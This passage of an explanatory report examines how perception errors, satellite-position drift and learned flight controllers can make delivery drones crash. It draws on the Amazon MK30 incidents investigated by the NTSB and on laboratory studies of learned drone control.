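In Cai and colleagues' simulated flights, which lasted about 106 seconds each, the software registered an average of 45 separate objects per flight. Of these, 23 per cent disappeared after a single image, and Cai and colleagues attributed them to artefacts of the background. Software can filter out such objects by waiting for a second image, which takes a tenth of a second, during which the MK30 travels 3 metres at cruising speed. Waiting does not filter out a shadow or reflection that persists from one image to the next.

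When a drone detects an obstacle that isn't there, it brakes, detours or gives up a landing. These responses are usually harmless over a field. In a narrow street, a detour may take the drone closer to a real building, and a drone that keeps abandoning its landing drains its battery while still above the crowd.

Phantom ground, when the drone mistakes something in the air for the ground, is more dangerous, because a drone that registers a landing switches off its motors. Many drones measure their height with lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times the reflections. A pulse that reflects off the ground 66 metres below returns after 440 billionths of a second, and one that reflects off a raindrop half a metre below the sensor returns after about 3. The software has to decide which reflection came from the ground. Wet asphalt reflects little light back to the sensor, so engineers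 may want to accept weaker reflections, but this also lets in more reflections from rain and dust. An ordinary threshold in hand-written code can cause this kind of error, even in a drone with no learned components.

### Wrong position between tall buildings

A satellite receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. The range it measures to satellite i is

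ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + c·b + εᵢ

where sᵢ is the satellite's position, x is the drone's, c is the speed of light, b is the clock error and εᵢ is any extra path length. When a tower blocks the direct line and the signal arrives off the wall on the other side of the street, εᵢ is the length of the detour. For a drone d metres from that wall and a satellite at elevation angle e directly across the street, the detour is 2d·cos e. At 15 metres and 40 degrees, it is 23 metres, and the only trace is that the signal arrives 77 billionths of a second late.

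With a fifth satellite, the receiver can detect that the ranges disagree, and with a sixth it can usually identify which one is wrong. In a narrow street, only four or five satellites may be in view, and some of their signals may be reflections. Autopilots also commonly discard a satellite position that lies implausibly far from the one the Kalman filter predicts. This stops a sudden jump of 20 metres but not an error that grows slowly, because the filter's estimate moves along with the error.

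Suppose a drone is flying down the middle of a street 20 metres wide when its satellite position starts to drift sideways at 0.4 m/s. The position loop corrects for the drift as it would for a gust, which moves the drone towards a façade at the same speed. The drone reaches the wall after 25 seconds, while its logged position stays on the centre line. Obstacle detection should stop the drone first, but the tall glass and concrete buildings that reflect satellite signals are also the surfaces that stereo cameras measure worst. Satellite positioning and obstacle detection therefore tend to fail in the same street, and multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent underestimates how often both fail together.

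Software can help correct the drone's position estimate by matching camera images to stored images or a three-dimensional map, and learned networks now often do this matching. They typically err by confusing repeated features. A façade repeats the same window dozens of times, so a match can have high confidence and still be wrong by exactly one floor or one row of windows. Streets photographed by day also look different after dark, when lit windows form a new pattern each evening.

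### People and landing spots

A drone about to drop a parcel or make an emergency landing must correctly identify what is below it. What looks like a flat roof may be a skylight, and a pale rectangle may be a concrete slab or the awning of a market stall. Amazon describes tests that vary what is beneath a drone hovering at 12 feet (3.7 metres) and check that it does not release a parcel when it should not.

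People are harder to recognise from above than from the side. From overhead, a standing adult appears as a head and shoulders about half a metre across, but most photographs of people, and so most readily available training images, are taken at eye level. Umbrellas, blankets and costumes change a person's outline, and in a dense crowd the outlines merge.

The danger from misclassified landing spots depends on how many spots are actually empty. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of empty spots as empty and wrongly labels 1 per cent of occupied spots as empty. Over a park where 990 of 1,000 possible landing spots are empty, it would list 891 empty spots and, on average, 0.1 occupied ones, so a spot chosen at random from the list would be occupied about once in 9,000 times. Over a packed square where only 10 of 1,000 are empty, it would list 9 empty spots and about 10 occupied ones,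 so a random choice would send the drone towards a person more often than not. An error rate measured over parks is therefore almost useless for predicting how safely the drone would choose a landing spot in a festival crowd.

### An onboard language model among pedestrians

Cai and colleagues, from Drexel University and the University of Pennsylvania, tried to make a drone keep more distance from a person than from a lamp post. A conventional planner treats both the same, as occupied space. In their system, a vision network marks the pixels that belong to a person, car or truck, and the software combines them with distance measurements to locate each object in three dimensions. A small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, receives the object's category, a one-line description of the scene and passages retrieved from safety notes. It outputs whether the object moves and the size of the box the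 drone should avoid. The planner keeps the drone out of that box, and leaves the box in place for three seconds if the object passes out of sight, for instance behind a parked van.

The language model never steers the drone. It takes about 0.8 seconds to produce an answer on the drone's computer, which is too slow to avoid a moving person, so the software stores the answer for each category and reuses it. Small models that process images directly took between 2.8 and 7.6 seconds on the same hardware. Sending one image to a server over the team's radio link would take about 8 seconds.

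In the main test, Cai and colleagues simulated a town with two moving cars and two pedestrians, and flew the same route 20 times with the conventional planner and 20 times with the full system. Collision events fell from 27 to 9, or from 1.35 to 0.45 per flight. Crashes fell from three to one, a difference they describe as within noise. If the two systems were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur about 60 per cent of the time. The average smallest clearance rose from 0.16 to 0.52 metres, which was also not statistically significant. But with the full system, the drone's path was 26 per cent longer and its manoeuvres were sharper.

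The reduction in collision events is the only safety result that met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.038). However, Cai and colleagues compared at least three safety measures, and the result would not pass a standard correction for three comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.017.

A larger reservation is that the language model answered no questions during the flights. The software had stored its answers for people, cars and trucks beforehand, and no other kinds of object appeared. The improvement must therefore come from larger margins and from remembering hidden objects, and the test cannot separate these two effects. A fixed table of three numbers chosen by an engineer might have worked as well. Cai and colleagues leave the comparison with such a table, and tests on objects the system has never encountered, to future work.

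The drone also averaged about half a metre per second, which is slower than a walking pedestrian and about one-sixtieth of an MK30's cruising speed. The simulation included no rain, glare or darkness. The test shows that the method can work at low speed in a simple town, but it cannot show how often a real drone would hit a real person.

In a second simulation, the drone had to land within half a metre of a target without coming within a metre of a moving person or vehicle. The planner without language input succeeded in 34 per cent of 50 attempts in an open field and 28 per cent in a town. Adding the language model without the safety notes or fixed answer format reduced success to 6 and 12 per cent, because malformed or invented answers disrupted the planner. The full system reached 96 and 74 per cent. Its 13 failures in 50 attempts in the town are compatible with a true failure rate of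 16 to 40 per cent. The fixed format guarantees only that the planner can read the answer, so a correctly formatted box can still be too small for a running child.

### The MK30 at Pendleton

Amazon says its MK30 drone uses trained algorithms for perception, so its crashes are relevant to the risk from learned components. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, has not named a learned component as a cause in any of its published findings on the crashes below.

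The drone has six propellers, takes off vertically and cruises on wings. A drone-traffic executive told the Detroit television station WXYZ that it weighs just under 80 pounds (36 kg) empty. Amazon tests it at Pendleton, Oregon, where two drones collided in September 2024 during trials with an engine out, according to Daleo's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* in FLYING.

Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, an MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house on the range. It was returning to land on an asphalt pad when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres) above the taxiway. Nobody was hurt. Ignoring air resistance, a 36 kg drone falling from 66 metres reaches the ground in just under four seconds with about 23,000 joules of energy, roughly 80 times that of the hardest blow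 in the ASSURE cadaver tests.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the accident (WPR25LA063) as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power, according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, an unofficial copy of the agency's record. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the agency told the New York Post the drones had "erroneously determined they had touched down".

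Accounts differ on whether it was raining. Bloomberg, which reviewed NTSB documents, reported that the drones flew in light rain and that the update had made their lidar sensors easier for rain to confuse. FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. Both accounts could be true, since a weather station can miss a local drizzle, but the official finding includes only the height error and its origin in the update.

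The NTSB did not find that "an AI malfunction" caused the crashes, although OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an automatically written entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes them to one. A changed setting for lidar reflections would fully explain the NTSB's finding, and neither the agency nor Amazon has said that the altered code was machine-learned.

Amazon suspended drone deliveries on 17 January 2025. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the crashes at Pendleton were "not the primary reason". The company attributed the suspension to dust around its Phoenix site, which it said could, in extremely rare cases, produce inaccurate height data. The FAA approved changes to the height sensing on 12 March. Rain and dust scatter lidar pulses in much the same way, so the two problems may be closely related even if Amazon found them separately.

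### The dispute over the landing switches

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two metal prongs under its body, called squat switches, which moved when the drone touched the ground. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27's software registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Three people familiar with the matter said the switches might have prevented the crashes.

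The arithmetic of such a vote supports them. Let p be the chance that the lidar reports a landing in mid-air and q the chance that a given switch does. The chance of a false landing is then

P = p · (1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p) · q²

Suppose rain makes the lidar error certain, so that p = 1, and each switch sticks once in 1,000 flights. P is then 0.2 per cent, so the vote would keep 998 of 1,000 drones in the air, whereas all 1,000 would fall without the switches or any other check.

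Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that "replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident". She said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that regulators had reviewed and validated the design, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models. Amazon's defence has some merit. Switches can bend, jam or fail to move on soft grass, and one of Bloomberg's sources linked their removal to a change in how the drones deliver parcels. Amazon had designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops parcels from about 13 feet (4 metres).

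But the first drone at Pendleton was returning to an asphalt pad, where a switch works well. Kudrna also said that Amazon now uses multiple sensor inputs to rule out accidents from a single errant lidar reading, which implies that one such reading could previously cause an accident. Metal prongs were one way to check the lidar. An ordinary barometer is another, since air pressure is about 8 hectopascals lower at 66 metres than on the ground, a difference it can easily measure. Amazon declined to describe its new system, so outsiders cannot judge whether its inputs are independent.

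### One error in several drones

If each drone had failed at random once in 10,000 flight hours, the chance of a second failing within four minutes of the first would have been about one in 150,000. Two failures that close together are strong evidence of a shared cause. Battery connectors wear out at different times in different drones, but a software update or a rain shower over a city reaches the whole fleet at once.

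If 20 drones are in the air and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling on that flight, the chance that two or more fall is about 1 in 50 million when their faults are independent. If one shared error brings down all 20 or none, that chance is 1 in 100,000, more than 500 times higher. The expected number of falls is 0.0002 in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is also the same. Both fleets would therefore get the same result against a target level of safety that limits average deaths per flight hour, even though one error could bring down every drone in the second fleet.

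The harm is still different when many drones fall together. With 0.01 people outdoors per square metre and a critical area of 10 m², a single falling drone hits someone about one time in ten. Twenty falling together hit at least one person 86 per cent of the time, and they can start several battery fires across a district at once. After a random fault, an operator can ground the fleet and look for the cause, but at Pendleton the operator had four minutes to respond.

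A software update also weakens the evidence from past flights. A fleet may have flown 100,000 hours without a false landing, but it did so with the old software.

### The cart, the crane and the cables

Amazon's next reported accident happened at Pendleton on 21 February 2025, during a test of what the company calls safe contingent landing. In this procedure, a drone that meets an unexpected obstacle, bad weather or multiple failures switches to vertical flight and uses its perception system to look for a clear place to land. For the test, staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the hovering MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended and struck the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then took off again without a command, oscillated and crashed.

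The NTSB found that the probable cause was the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical failure beforehand. This is the MK30 finding most relevant to obstacle avoidance, and it shows how a drone can fly into one hazard while responding to another. The agency did not explain why the software missed the cart or why the drone took off again.

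On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The NTSB's narratives, which Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reprints, allow a close reconstruction:

- At about 6.58 a.m., Amazon's ground crew scanned the surroundings from a rooftop, as it did each morning and again around midday, and found no obstruction.
- Between 7.30 and 8.00, workers raised the crane, which had arrived on site at 5.30. They extended it to about 197 feet (60 metres). The drones' planned height was about 200 feet.
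- At 9.49, the first drone hit the boom, about 1.25 miles (2 km) from its base.
- At 9.56, the second drone left the base on a similar route.
- At 9.58, it hit the crane too, while the operator was examining the first impact.

Both drones fell to the ground, and a battery fire broke out. The NTSB recorded no injuries, though Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that one person was examined for smoke inhalation.

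The crane went up at least half an hour after the scan and stood for almost two hours before the first collision. The operator's information about the city was therefore out of date, but a drone with working obstacle detection should still have avoided the boom. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of the agency's records, lists daylight, calm wind and ten miles' visibility, which rules out rain and makes fog very unlikely. The drones were flying east in the morning with the sun ahead and to the right, but nothing in the narratives suggests that glare played a part.

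The flight data leave the last seconds unclear. The first drone's recording stopped at a height of about 200 feet, about 150 feet (46 metres) before the crane. The crane operator estimated that both drones struck between 150 and 165 feet high, so either that estimate was low or the drone descended in the last second or two. The second drone dropped from 200 to 60 feet in four seconds, and its signal ended 160 feet beyond the crane. This is consistent with either a fall after the impact or a steep dive that began as an attempt to avoid the boom.

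The NTSB's factual report gives no probable cause. Amazon's internal review found no fault in its systems, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, a digest of other outlets' coverage. If the systems worked as designed, the design did not reliably detect a crane boom in clear weather. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) attributed the crashes to either the onboard systems or the pre-flight planning, but the collisions required both to fail. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle pointed to "a systemic problem". The shared cause was probably an outdated map combined with identical detection software. A rule that stopped launches as soon as a drone went missing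 might have saved the second aircraft, which took off seven minutes after the first one's data ended. The narratives do not indicate what Amazon's staff knew at that point.

An Amazon MK30 drone clipped an overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, at about 12.45 p.m. on 18 November 2025 as it climbed away from a customer's garden. Amazon said the drone made a safe contingent landing, and the company reported the event to the FAA and paid for the repair. Video that CNBC reviewed showed a propeller caught in the line and the motors shutting down before what Air Freight News calls a controlled descent. The FAA opened an inquiry, and FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* identifies the aircraft as N139PA. The NTSB declined to investigate. Amazon has not said whether the cable was on its map or whether the drone's sensors detected it.

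Early in 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas. Cessy Johnson, a resident who was filming, said it moved slowly towards the building before pieces fell off and it dropped to the ground, smoking. The fire department found no fire and little damage to the building. Amazon apologised and said it was investigating the cause (Ryan, *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*). The slow approach is consistent with the drone failing to detect the wall or misjudging its position, but equally with a motor fault or a gust. Without a published finding, the crash is not evidence for any of these causes.

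On Friday 20 November 2026, at about 4.30 p.m., an Amazon drone delivered shampoo to a house in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. Mint reports that the customer, Jim Brennan, said he realised the drone would come up under a wire. It hit the fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and crashed onto the neighbour's garage, damaging the roof. According to the FAA's preliminary report, it also became entangled in power lines. Amazon said the drone had "landed on a resident's garage" and that nobody was injured. The neighbour said that on a summer evening his family might have been in the garden.

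The NTSB had not decided whether to investigate by the following Monday. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* later reported that both agencies were investigating. Michael Healander, a drone-traffic executive, told WXYZ that some places are not mapped well enough and suggested adding more detection to the aircraft itself. The drone had evidently reached its delivery position without touching the cable. If it climbed by a slightly different path, a drift of a metre could have brought it into the cable, but Amazon has published no flight data.

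Amazon says it delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone in 2026. If the crashes in Richardson and Huntington Woods were the only ones into structures that year, the rate was between one in 100,000 and one in 500,000 deliveries. The true rate could be higher because operators must report an accident to the FAA only if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 in damage to other people's property. WXYZ's sources also said that Huntington Woods was not the first emergency in Michigan, which Amazon has not confirmed. At Amazon's stated pace of nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, even a rate of one in 500,000 would mean another crash into a building or cable about every twelve weeks.

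## Learned flight controllers outside their training conditions

The MK30 drones at Pendleton cut their motors because of a wrong height reading. A drone can also lose control because its flight controller commands the wrong thrust, even when its state estimate is right and its path is clear. Learned controllers are most likely to make this error in situations their training did not include. No investigator has attributed any of the crashes above to a learned flight controller, so evidence of this failure comes almost entirely from laboratories.

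### What a policy practises

Eschmann and colleagues published their training method in enough detail to follow. A hundred times a simulated second, the policy receives 22 numbers: the drone's position relative to its target, its orientation, its velocity, its rotation speed and the last four motor commands. It returns four new motor commands. The simulator computes where the drone goes and pays a reward of

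r = 1.5 − d − 0.2·φ − ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ − 100·[trial ended]

Here d is the distance from the target in metres, φ is an angle that grows with the heading error, and aₜ − aₜ₋₁ is the change in motor commands since the previous step. The last term applies only when a trial ends because the drone strays too far, flies too fast or spins too quickly. The 1.5 is a bonus for each step in the air. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, hovering perfectly forever earns 1.5/(1 − 0.99), or 150 points. A crash can therefore lose the controller up to 250 points, while hovering half a metre off target loses it 50. Training penalises crashes heavily, but only crashes in the simulator.

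The simulator gives each drone its own mass, size, thrust, inertia and motor delay, and applies a random force to imitate wind. These properties stay fixed throughout a trial, so training never includes a propeller breaking or a parcel being dropped in mid-flight.

Other groups start from one known drone and vary its properties. For a palm-sized drone, *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) varies mass by up to 10 per cent either way, inertia, thrust and motor response by up to 20 per cent, and the centre of gravity by up to 1 cm. It also allows errors of up to 15 degrees in the attitude reading.

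In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such variation. They trained networks to race small drones through gates and flew each network three times for 12 seconds. On the smaller drone, the network trained without variation passed 46 gates in simulation but only 5, 5 and 7 in the real flights. With 10 per cent variation, the real drone passed 38 or 39 gates per flight at an average of 7.1 m/s. With 30 per cent, it flew more cautiously, passing 37 gates at 6.4 m/s.

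A learned flight controller may crash outside its training range, or it may keep flying less accurately. In simulation, networks trained for one of the two racing drones crashed in at least 99.8 per cent of runs on the other. Eschmann and colleagues' network was trained on drones whose motors could lift up to five times the drone's weight. It kept a simulated drone that could lift 12 times its weight stable, but at a noticeably wrong height. In both cases the networks kept sending motor commands as usual, with no signal that the situation was unfamiliar.

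### Learning only part of the controller

The conventional cascade of loops has no training range, but engineers often tune its gains near hover, and its integral term, which removes steady errors such as the effect of a constant wind, takes time to build up. One compromise keeps the cascade and learns only a correction:

u = u_cascade + Δ

The learned part, Δ, usually compensates for a force that the engineers' equations leave out. Engineers can cap Δ, which limits how much a wrong correction can disturb the flight. In 2022, O'Connell and colleagues used a learned model of wind effects to hold a drone in place against fast wind in a wind tunnel. According to *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), methods that estimate the disturbing force can typically counter only slow, nearly constant disturbances. Much of the wind at a street corner changes too quickly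 for these methods.

The learned part can also sit on top. Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *GustPilot*, trained a policy that chooses a velocity and left the rest to conventional loops. They flew a 50-gram drone through gates indoors while fans blew on it, and compared two inner controllers under the same design of policy. One was the drone's standard PID controller. The other, called incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), corrects the thrust per kilogram by the acceleration that is missing:

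new thrust = last thrust + (wanted acceleration − measured acceleration)

INDI needs no model of the wind, because the accelerometer measures the wind's effect directly. The drone completed the course in 39 of 40 flights with INDI and in 15 of 40 with PID. In two of the four set-ups, it completed none of the 20 flights with PID. The experiment shows the value of a good inner-loop controller, but not whether the learned part helped, because it included no conventional planner for comparison.

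Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) found in *Leveling the Playing Field* that earlier studies favouring fully learned controllers typically optimised the network for the task on which they scored it, but hand-tuned the conventional controller or withheld the upcoming path from it. When they tuned both on the same objective in simulation, most of the learned controller's advantage disappeared. The learned controller recovered faster from a disturbance, which matters more when a gust pushes a drone towards a façade. The conventional one settled closer to the path, which matters more when a drone hovers over a garden.

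### Strong wind and motors at their limit

The force of wind on a drone grows with the square of the wind speed. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* trained its policy with random pushes of up to a tenth of the drone's weight. On a 1 kg drone with a drag area (drag coefficient times frontal area) of 0.03 m², a wind of about 7 m/s pushes that hard. A 15 m/s gust pushes with about four tenths of the weight, four times the largest push in training.

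The failure begins when the drone tilts too little for the wind and slides sideways. If uncorrected, a push equal to a fifth of the drone's weight moves it one metre in the first second and four metres after two seconds. Its position error may then exceed any in the simulated trials, and the policy's commands can become erratic. Someone on the pavement would see the drone lurch sideways for no apparent reason. The conventional PID loop failed like this in Habel and colleagues' four-fan course, where the drone crashed as soon as it entered the wind.

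A correct command still fails if the motors have no spare thrust. A drone whose motors can lift R times its weight cannot hold its height if it tilts past the angle whose cosine is 1/R. The largest drone Eschmann and colleagues flew has an R of about 3.2, so its limit is 72 degrees. They then doubled its weight to 2.4 kg with a load of water bottles. If the 3.2 applies to the empty drone, this halved R to 1.6 and lowered the limit to 51 degrees. The drone could still hover with the full load, and it could follow a path with half the load.

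Steering draws on the same reserve. Once the motors on one side reach full speed, the drone must lose height or give up control of its attitude. A bystander would hear a steady whine and see the drone sink and drift downwind. Training in simulation can include these limits, but the real limits fall as the battery drains. Ferede and colleagues tested this effect by making each set of three flights on one charge, and found almost no loss of performance on the last flight, when the battery was nearly empty.

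### Damaged propellers and moving loads

Feedback control can mask damage until shortly before a drone loses control. For *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues trimmed a small drone's propeller blades in steps and made 247 flights with zero, 10 or 15 per cent damage, some in wind. With 10 per cent damage, the drone followed nearly the same path as it did undamaged. At 15 per cent it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and at around 30 per cent it did so consistently. A similar drone with different software could hover with 55 per cent damage. Both drones used conventional controllers, so damage tolerance depends heavily on the control software even when none of it is learned.

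These losses of control were flyaways, in which the rotor speeds oscillate violently and the drone climbs out of control. It climbs partly because lift grows with the square of rotor speed, so a rotor that alternates between 50 and 150 per cent of its hover speed produces 25 per cent more lift on average than one turning steadily at hover speed. People below would hear a harsh buzz and see the drone shoot upwards. It would come down later, possibly in another street.

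It is unclear whether a learned controller would cope better with a chipped blade. Eschmann and colleagues' network coped with mixed propellers, although every simulated drone it trained on had four equal rotors. But a damaged blade also shakes the sensors, and the network had trained on perfect sensor readings.

If a parcel slips sideways, the rotors on that side have to work harder, and their motors reach their limit first. The drone leans and drifts towards that side. The damage study by van Beers and colleagues shows a mild version of this effect in a drone whose battery sat towards the rear. Damage to the rear propellers brought it closer to instability than damage to the front ones.

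A drone that weighs 10 kg including a 2 kg parcel has a quarter more thrust than it needs as soon as it releases the parcel. Unless the controller reacts, the drone rises about 30 centimetres in half a second. A policy with memory must then work out the drone's new weight, a change that never occurs in a simulator that keeps the drone's properties fixed.

### Late readings and oscillating commands

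Every controller acts on slightly old information. During a delay of τ seconds, a swing that repeats f times a second advances by 360·f·τ degrees. If the total lag around the loop reaches 180 degrees, the correction arrives in step with the swing and makes it larger. A loop that is 45 degrees short of this limit at five swings a second reaches it with 25 milliseconds of extra delay.

Eschmann and colleagues saw slow up-and-down swings in some of their real drones. They reproduced the swings in simulation by delaying the velocity reading by 10 to 30 milliseconds, and concluded that such delays account for a large part of the gap between simulation and reality. Their simulator varied the motors' delay but not the sensors'. The inner loop's design can also cause delay. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports a lag of about 200 milliseconds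 in simulation when the inner loop tracked only the drone's orientation, and almost none when it also tracked a target rotation speed. At cruising speed, the MK30 travels 6 metres in 200 milliseconds.

Motor commands can also oscillate many times a second. A policy that reacts strongly to small errors also reacts to sensor noise, so the motors keep speeding up and slowing down. This heats them and drains the battery, which leaves less thrust for the next gust. Eschmann and colleagues' reward penalizes changes in motor commands to discourage this oscillation. From the ground, the first sign would be a rough, uneven sound from a drone that still seemed to be flying normally.

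### Rewards that favour speed over margin

A policy can work exactly as trained and still fly too close to its limits. Ferede and colleagues' reward function gives one point per metre of progress towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotation. A collision subtracts 10 points and ends the trial. With later rewards discounted, a clean 12-second trial at 7 m/s scores about 49 points, and flying a tenth faster adds about 5. A collision at the start leaves a score of −10, so the faster policy still scores better on average if it raises the chance of such a collision by less than 8 percentage points.

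The same trade-off appeared in simulation. As the variation in training fell from 30 per cent to zero, the larger drone's average reward rose from 74 to 99, but its crash rate also rose, from 0.1 to 2 per cent.

Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, took this approach to a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where their drone beat the other autonomous entries and three human world champions. An earlier system called Swift had first beaten champion pilots in 2022, after training with a motion-capture system. The MonoRace drone reached 100 km/h with one camera and no external positioning. Among the team's six networks, the faster ones were less reliable. The fastest flew the course in under 17 seconds, while the most reliable took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its five failures to development or hardware problems. Their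 simulator predicted real crash rates poorly because it did not accurately model errors in the camera-based state estimate.

Parcel delivery needs a different reward, but the designer faces the same choice of weights. If the reward favours short flight times and penalises only contact, the policy will learn to take corners close to walls. The flight would look smooth to passers-by until a gust pushed the drone across the last half metre into the wall.

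### Adaptation that follows a faulty sensor

Eschmann and colleagues tested how much information their network's memory holds about the drone it is flying. A linear formula could accurately estimate a simulated drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from that memory (R² = 0.95). They also found that the network relies too much on velocity readings when it adapts to a drone, and they say drift in satellite positioning could disturb it.

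If the velocity reading lags, the drone seems to respond weakly to thrust, so the network commands more. The drone overshoots, the reading shows this late, and the next correction is too strong in the other direction. A wrong reading in a conventional loop produces a wrong correction, but in an adaptive one it also changes how the controller responds to later errors. The drone would bob up and down, perhaps with growing swings. The swings Eschmann and colleagues observed did not lead to a crash.

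A controller that adapts more slowly reacts less to noise but also benefits less from adapting. In *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation* (2026), a palm-sized drone flew in changing wind, close to a surface, and with a hanging load one-fifth of its weight. The learned controller had the lowest tracking error in every test. Its lead was smaller than in simulation because it used smaller updates to avoid overreacting to noisy data. With the updates switched off, the error near the surface more than doubled.

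*Learning on the Fly* (2025) retrains the policy during flight, so the drone lands with a different policy from the one engineers tested. A real drone adapted to an unfamiliar wind within two or three updates.

### Warning signs before control fails

Some of these failures build up gradually. In *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (July 2026), van Beers, Solanki and colleagues try to detect them in time by using the fact that a system close to instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If each deviation shrinks to a fraction φ of itself between one reading and the next, 3 per cent of a disturbance remains after five readings when φ is 0.5, and 77 per cent when φ is 0.95. For such a system, φ equals the correlation between successive readings, known as the lag-1 autocorrelation, so a rise towards 1 is a warning.

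The software tracks differences in rotor speed between the left and right sides, the front and back, and the two diagonal pairs. It takes 500 readings a second, subtracts a moving average and computes the correlation over the last 50 readings (0.1 seconds). It then compares recent correlations with those from normal flight and with values near 1. Three detectors make this comparison over windows of different lengths, up to 1.5 seconds. The detectors with shorter windows react first, and the software uses their alarms to estimate when the detector with the longest window will raise its own.

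The test data contain 91 real losses of control on four drones weighing between 56 and 510 grams. In 83 of them, the experimenters had deliberately spun one of the two lightest drones at up to 2,000 degrees per second. For these spins, loss of control meant a roll or pitch beyond 90 degrees. At 2,000 degrees per second, a drone turns 50 degrees before a motor with a 25-millisecond delay responds, so the motor pushes in the wrong place. The other eight losses were flyaways on the two heavier drones.

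The method detected 90 of the 91 events, and in the remaining flight it raised the alarm before the dangerous manoeuvre had begun. It gave false alarms in 5 of 31 normal flights, which would mean many needless emergency landings in a delivery fleet. On the lightest drone, neural networks trained to forecast the same events raised premature alarms in at least 6 of 49 flights, compared with one for this method. The forecast gave up to 0.9 seconds' warning, with an average of 0.44 seconds on that drone. That is enough time for software to switch to a backup controller, but hardly enough for a person to react.

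The timing was much less accurate for flyaways. On the drone that flew outdoors, the forecast was off by an average of 3.1 seconds. The claim that the method works on new drones without adjustment needs some qualification, because van Beers and colleagues took the reference for normal flight from each new drone and shortened the averaging windows for one of them. The researchers exclude collisions and sudden breakages, which give no gradual warning.

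All four drones used conventional controllers. The method needs only rotor speeds, so it could in principle monitor a learned controller. However, a network may switch abruptly from steady flight to oscillation when its input leaves the range it was trained on, which would give the signal little time to rise.

### What conventional controllers fail to survive

Leaving learned controllers out also has a drawback. The clearest evidence comes from *REFLEX* (Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues, 2026), in which a 371-gram drone with a soft, ring-shaped frame flew into a wall at 5 m/s. The drone recovered from 1 of 14 impacts with the standard PX4 autopilot and from 19 of 22 with a learned recovery mode, including 15 in a row during a single flight.

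The standard autopilot failed because the impact reversed the drone's velocity within tens of milliseconds, and its Kalman filter rejected the correct readings as implausible for at least a second. During that time, the filter's velocity estimate stayed near zero while the drone flew backwards at more than 4 m/s. Ten of the 14 flights ended in a safety net 7.5 metres from the wall.

The recovery policy avoids the problem by leaving out position, velocity, heading and height. It uses only acceleration, rotation speed, the direction of gravity and its own last command, and it outputs a total thrust and three rotation speeds. Hermeler and colleagues trained it on the drone's state just after 47 real collisions. After 0.3 seconds, the software resets the filter. Once the estimate agrees with the measurements, the software returns control to the autopilot, typically 0.74 seconds after the impact.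 All three failures happened after the autopilot took over again, when the velocity estimate was wrong again.

Suppose a drone hits a wall once in 10,000 flight hours. Raising the recovery rate from 7 to 86 per cent would then prevent 79 falls per million flight hours. The recovery mode would cancel that benefit if it caused one extra fall about every 13,000 flight hours. That is unlikely for a policy that flies for less than a second at a time, provided it does not switch on by mistake.

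However, Hermeler and colleagues did not test a conventional recovery controller with the same filter reset, so they cannot tell how much of the gain comes from learning. At 3 m/s, the learned mode recovered from 9 of 11 impacts and the standard autopilot from 10 of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their drone's frame is also far softer than that of an ordinary drone, whose propellers may break on contact.

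Eschmann and colleagues offer broader but less systematic evidence. Their network recovered after a blow from below tilted a drone by more than 90 degrees, though the drone lost height. They did not test a conventional controller with the same blow. The network also showed no instability outdoors in 7 m/s wind with gusts of 10 m/s.

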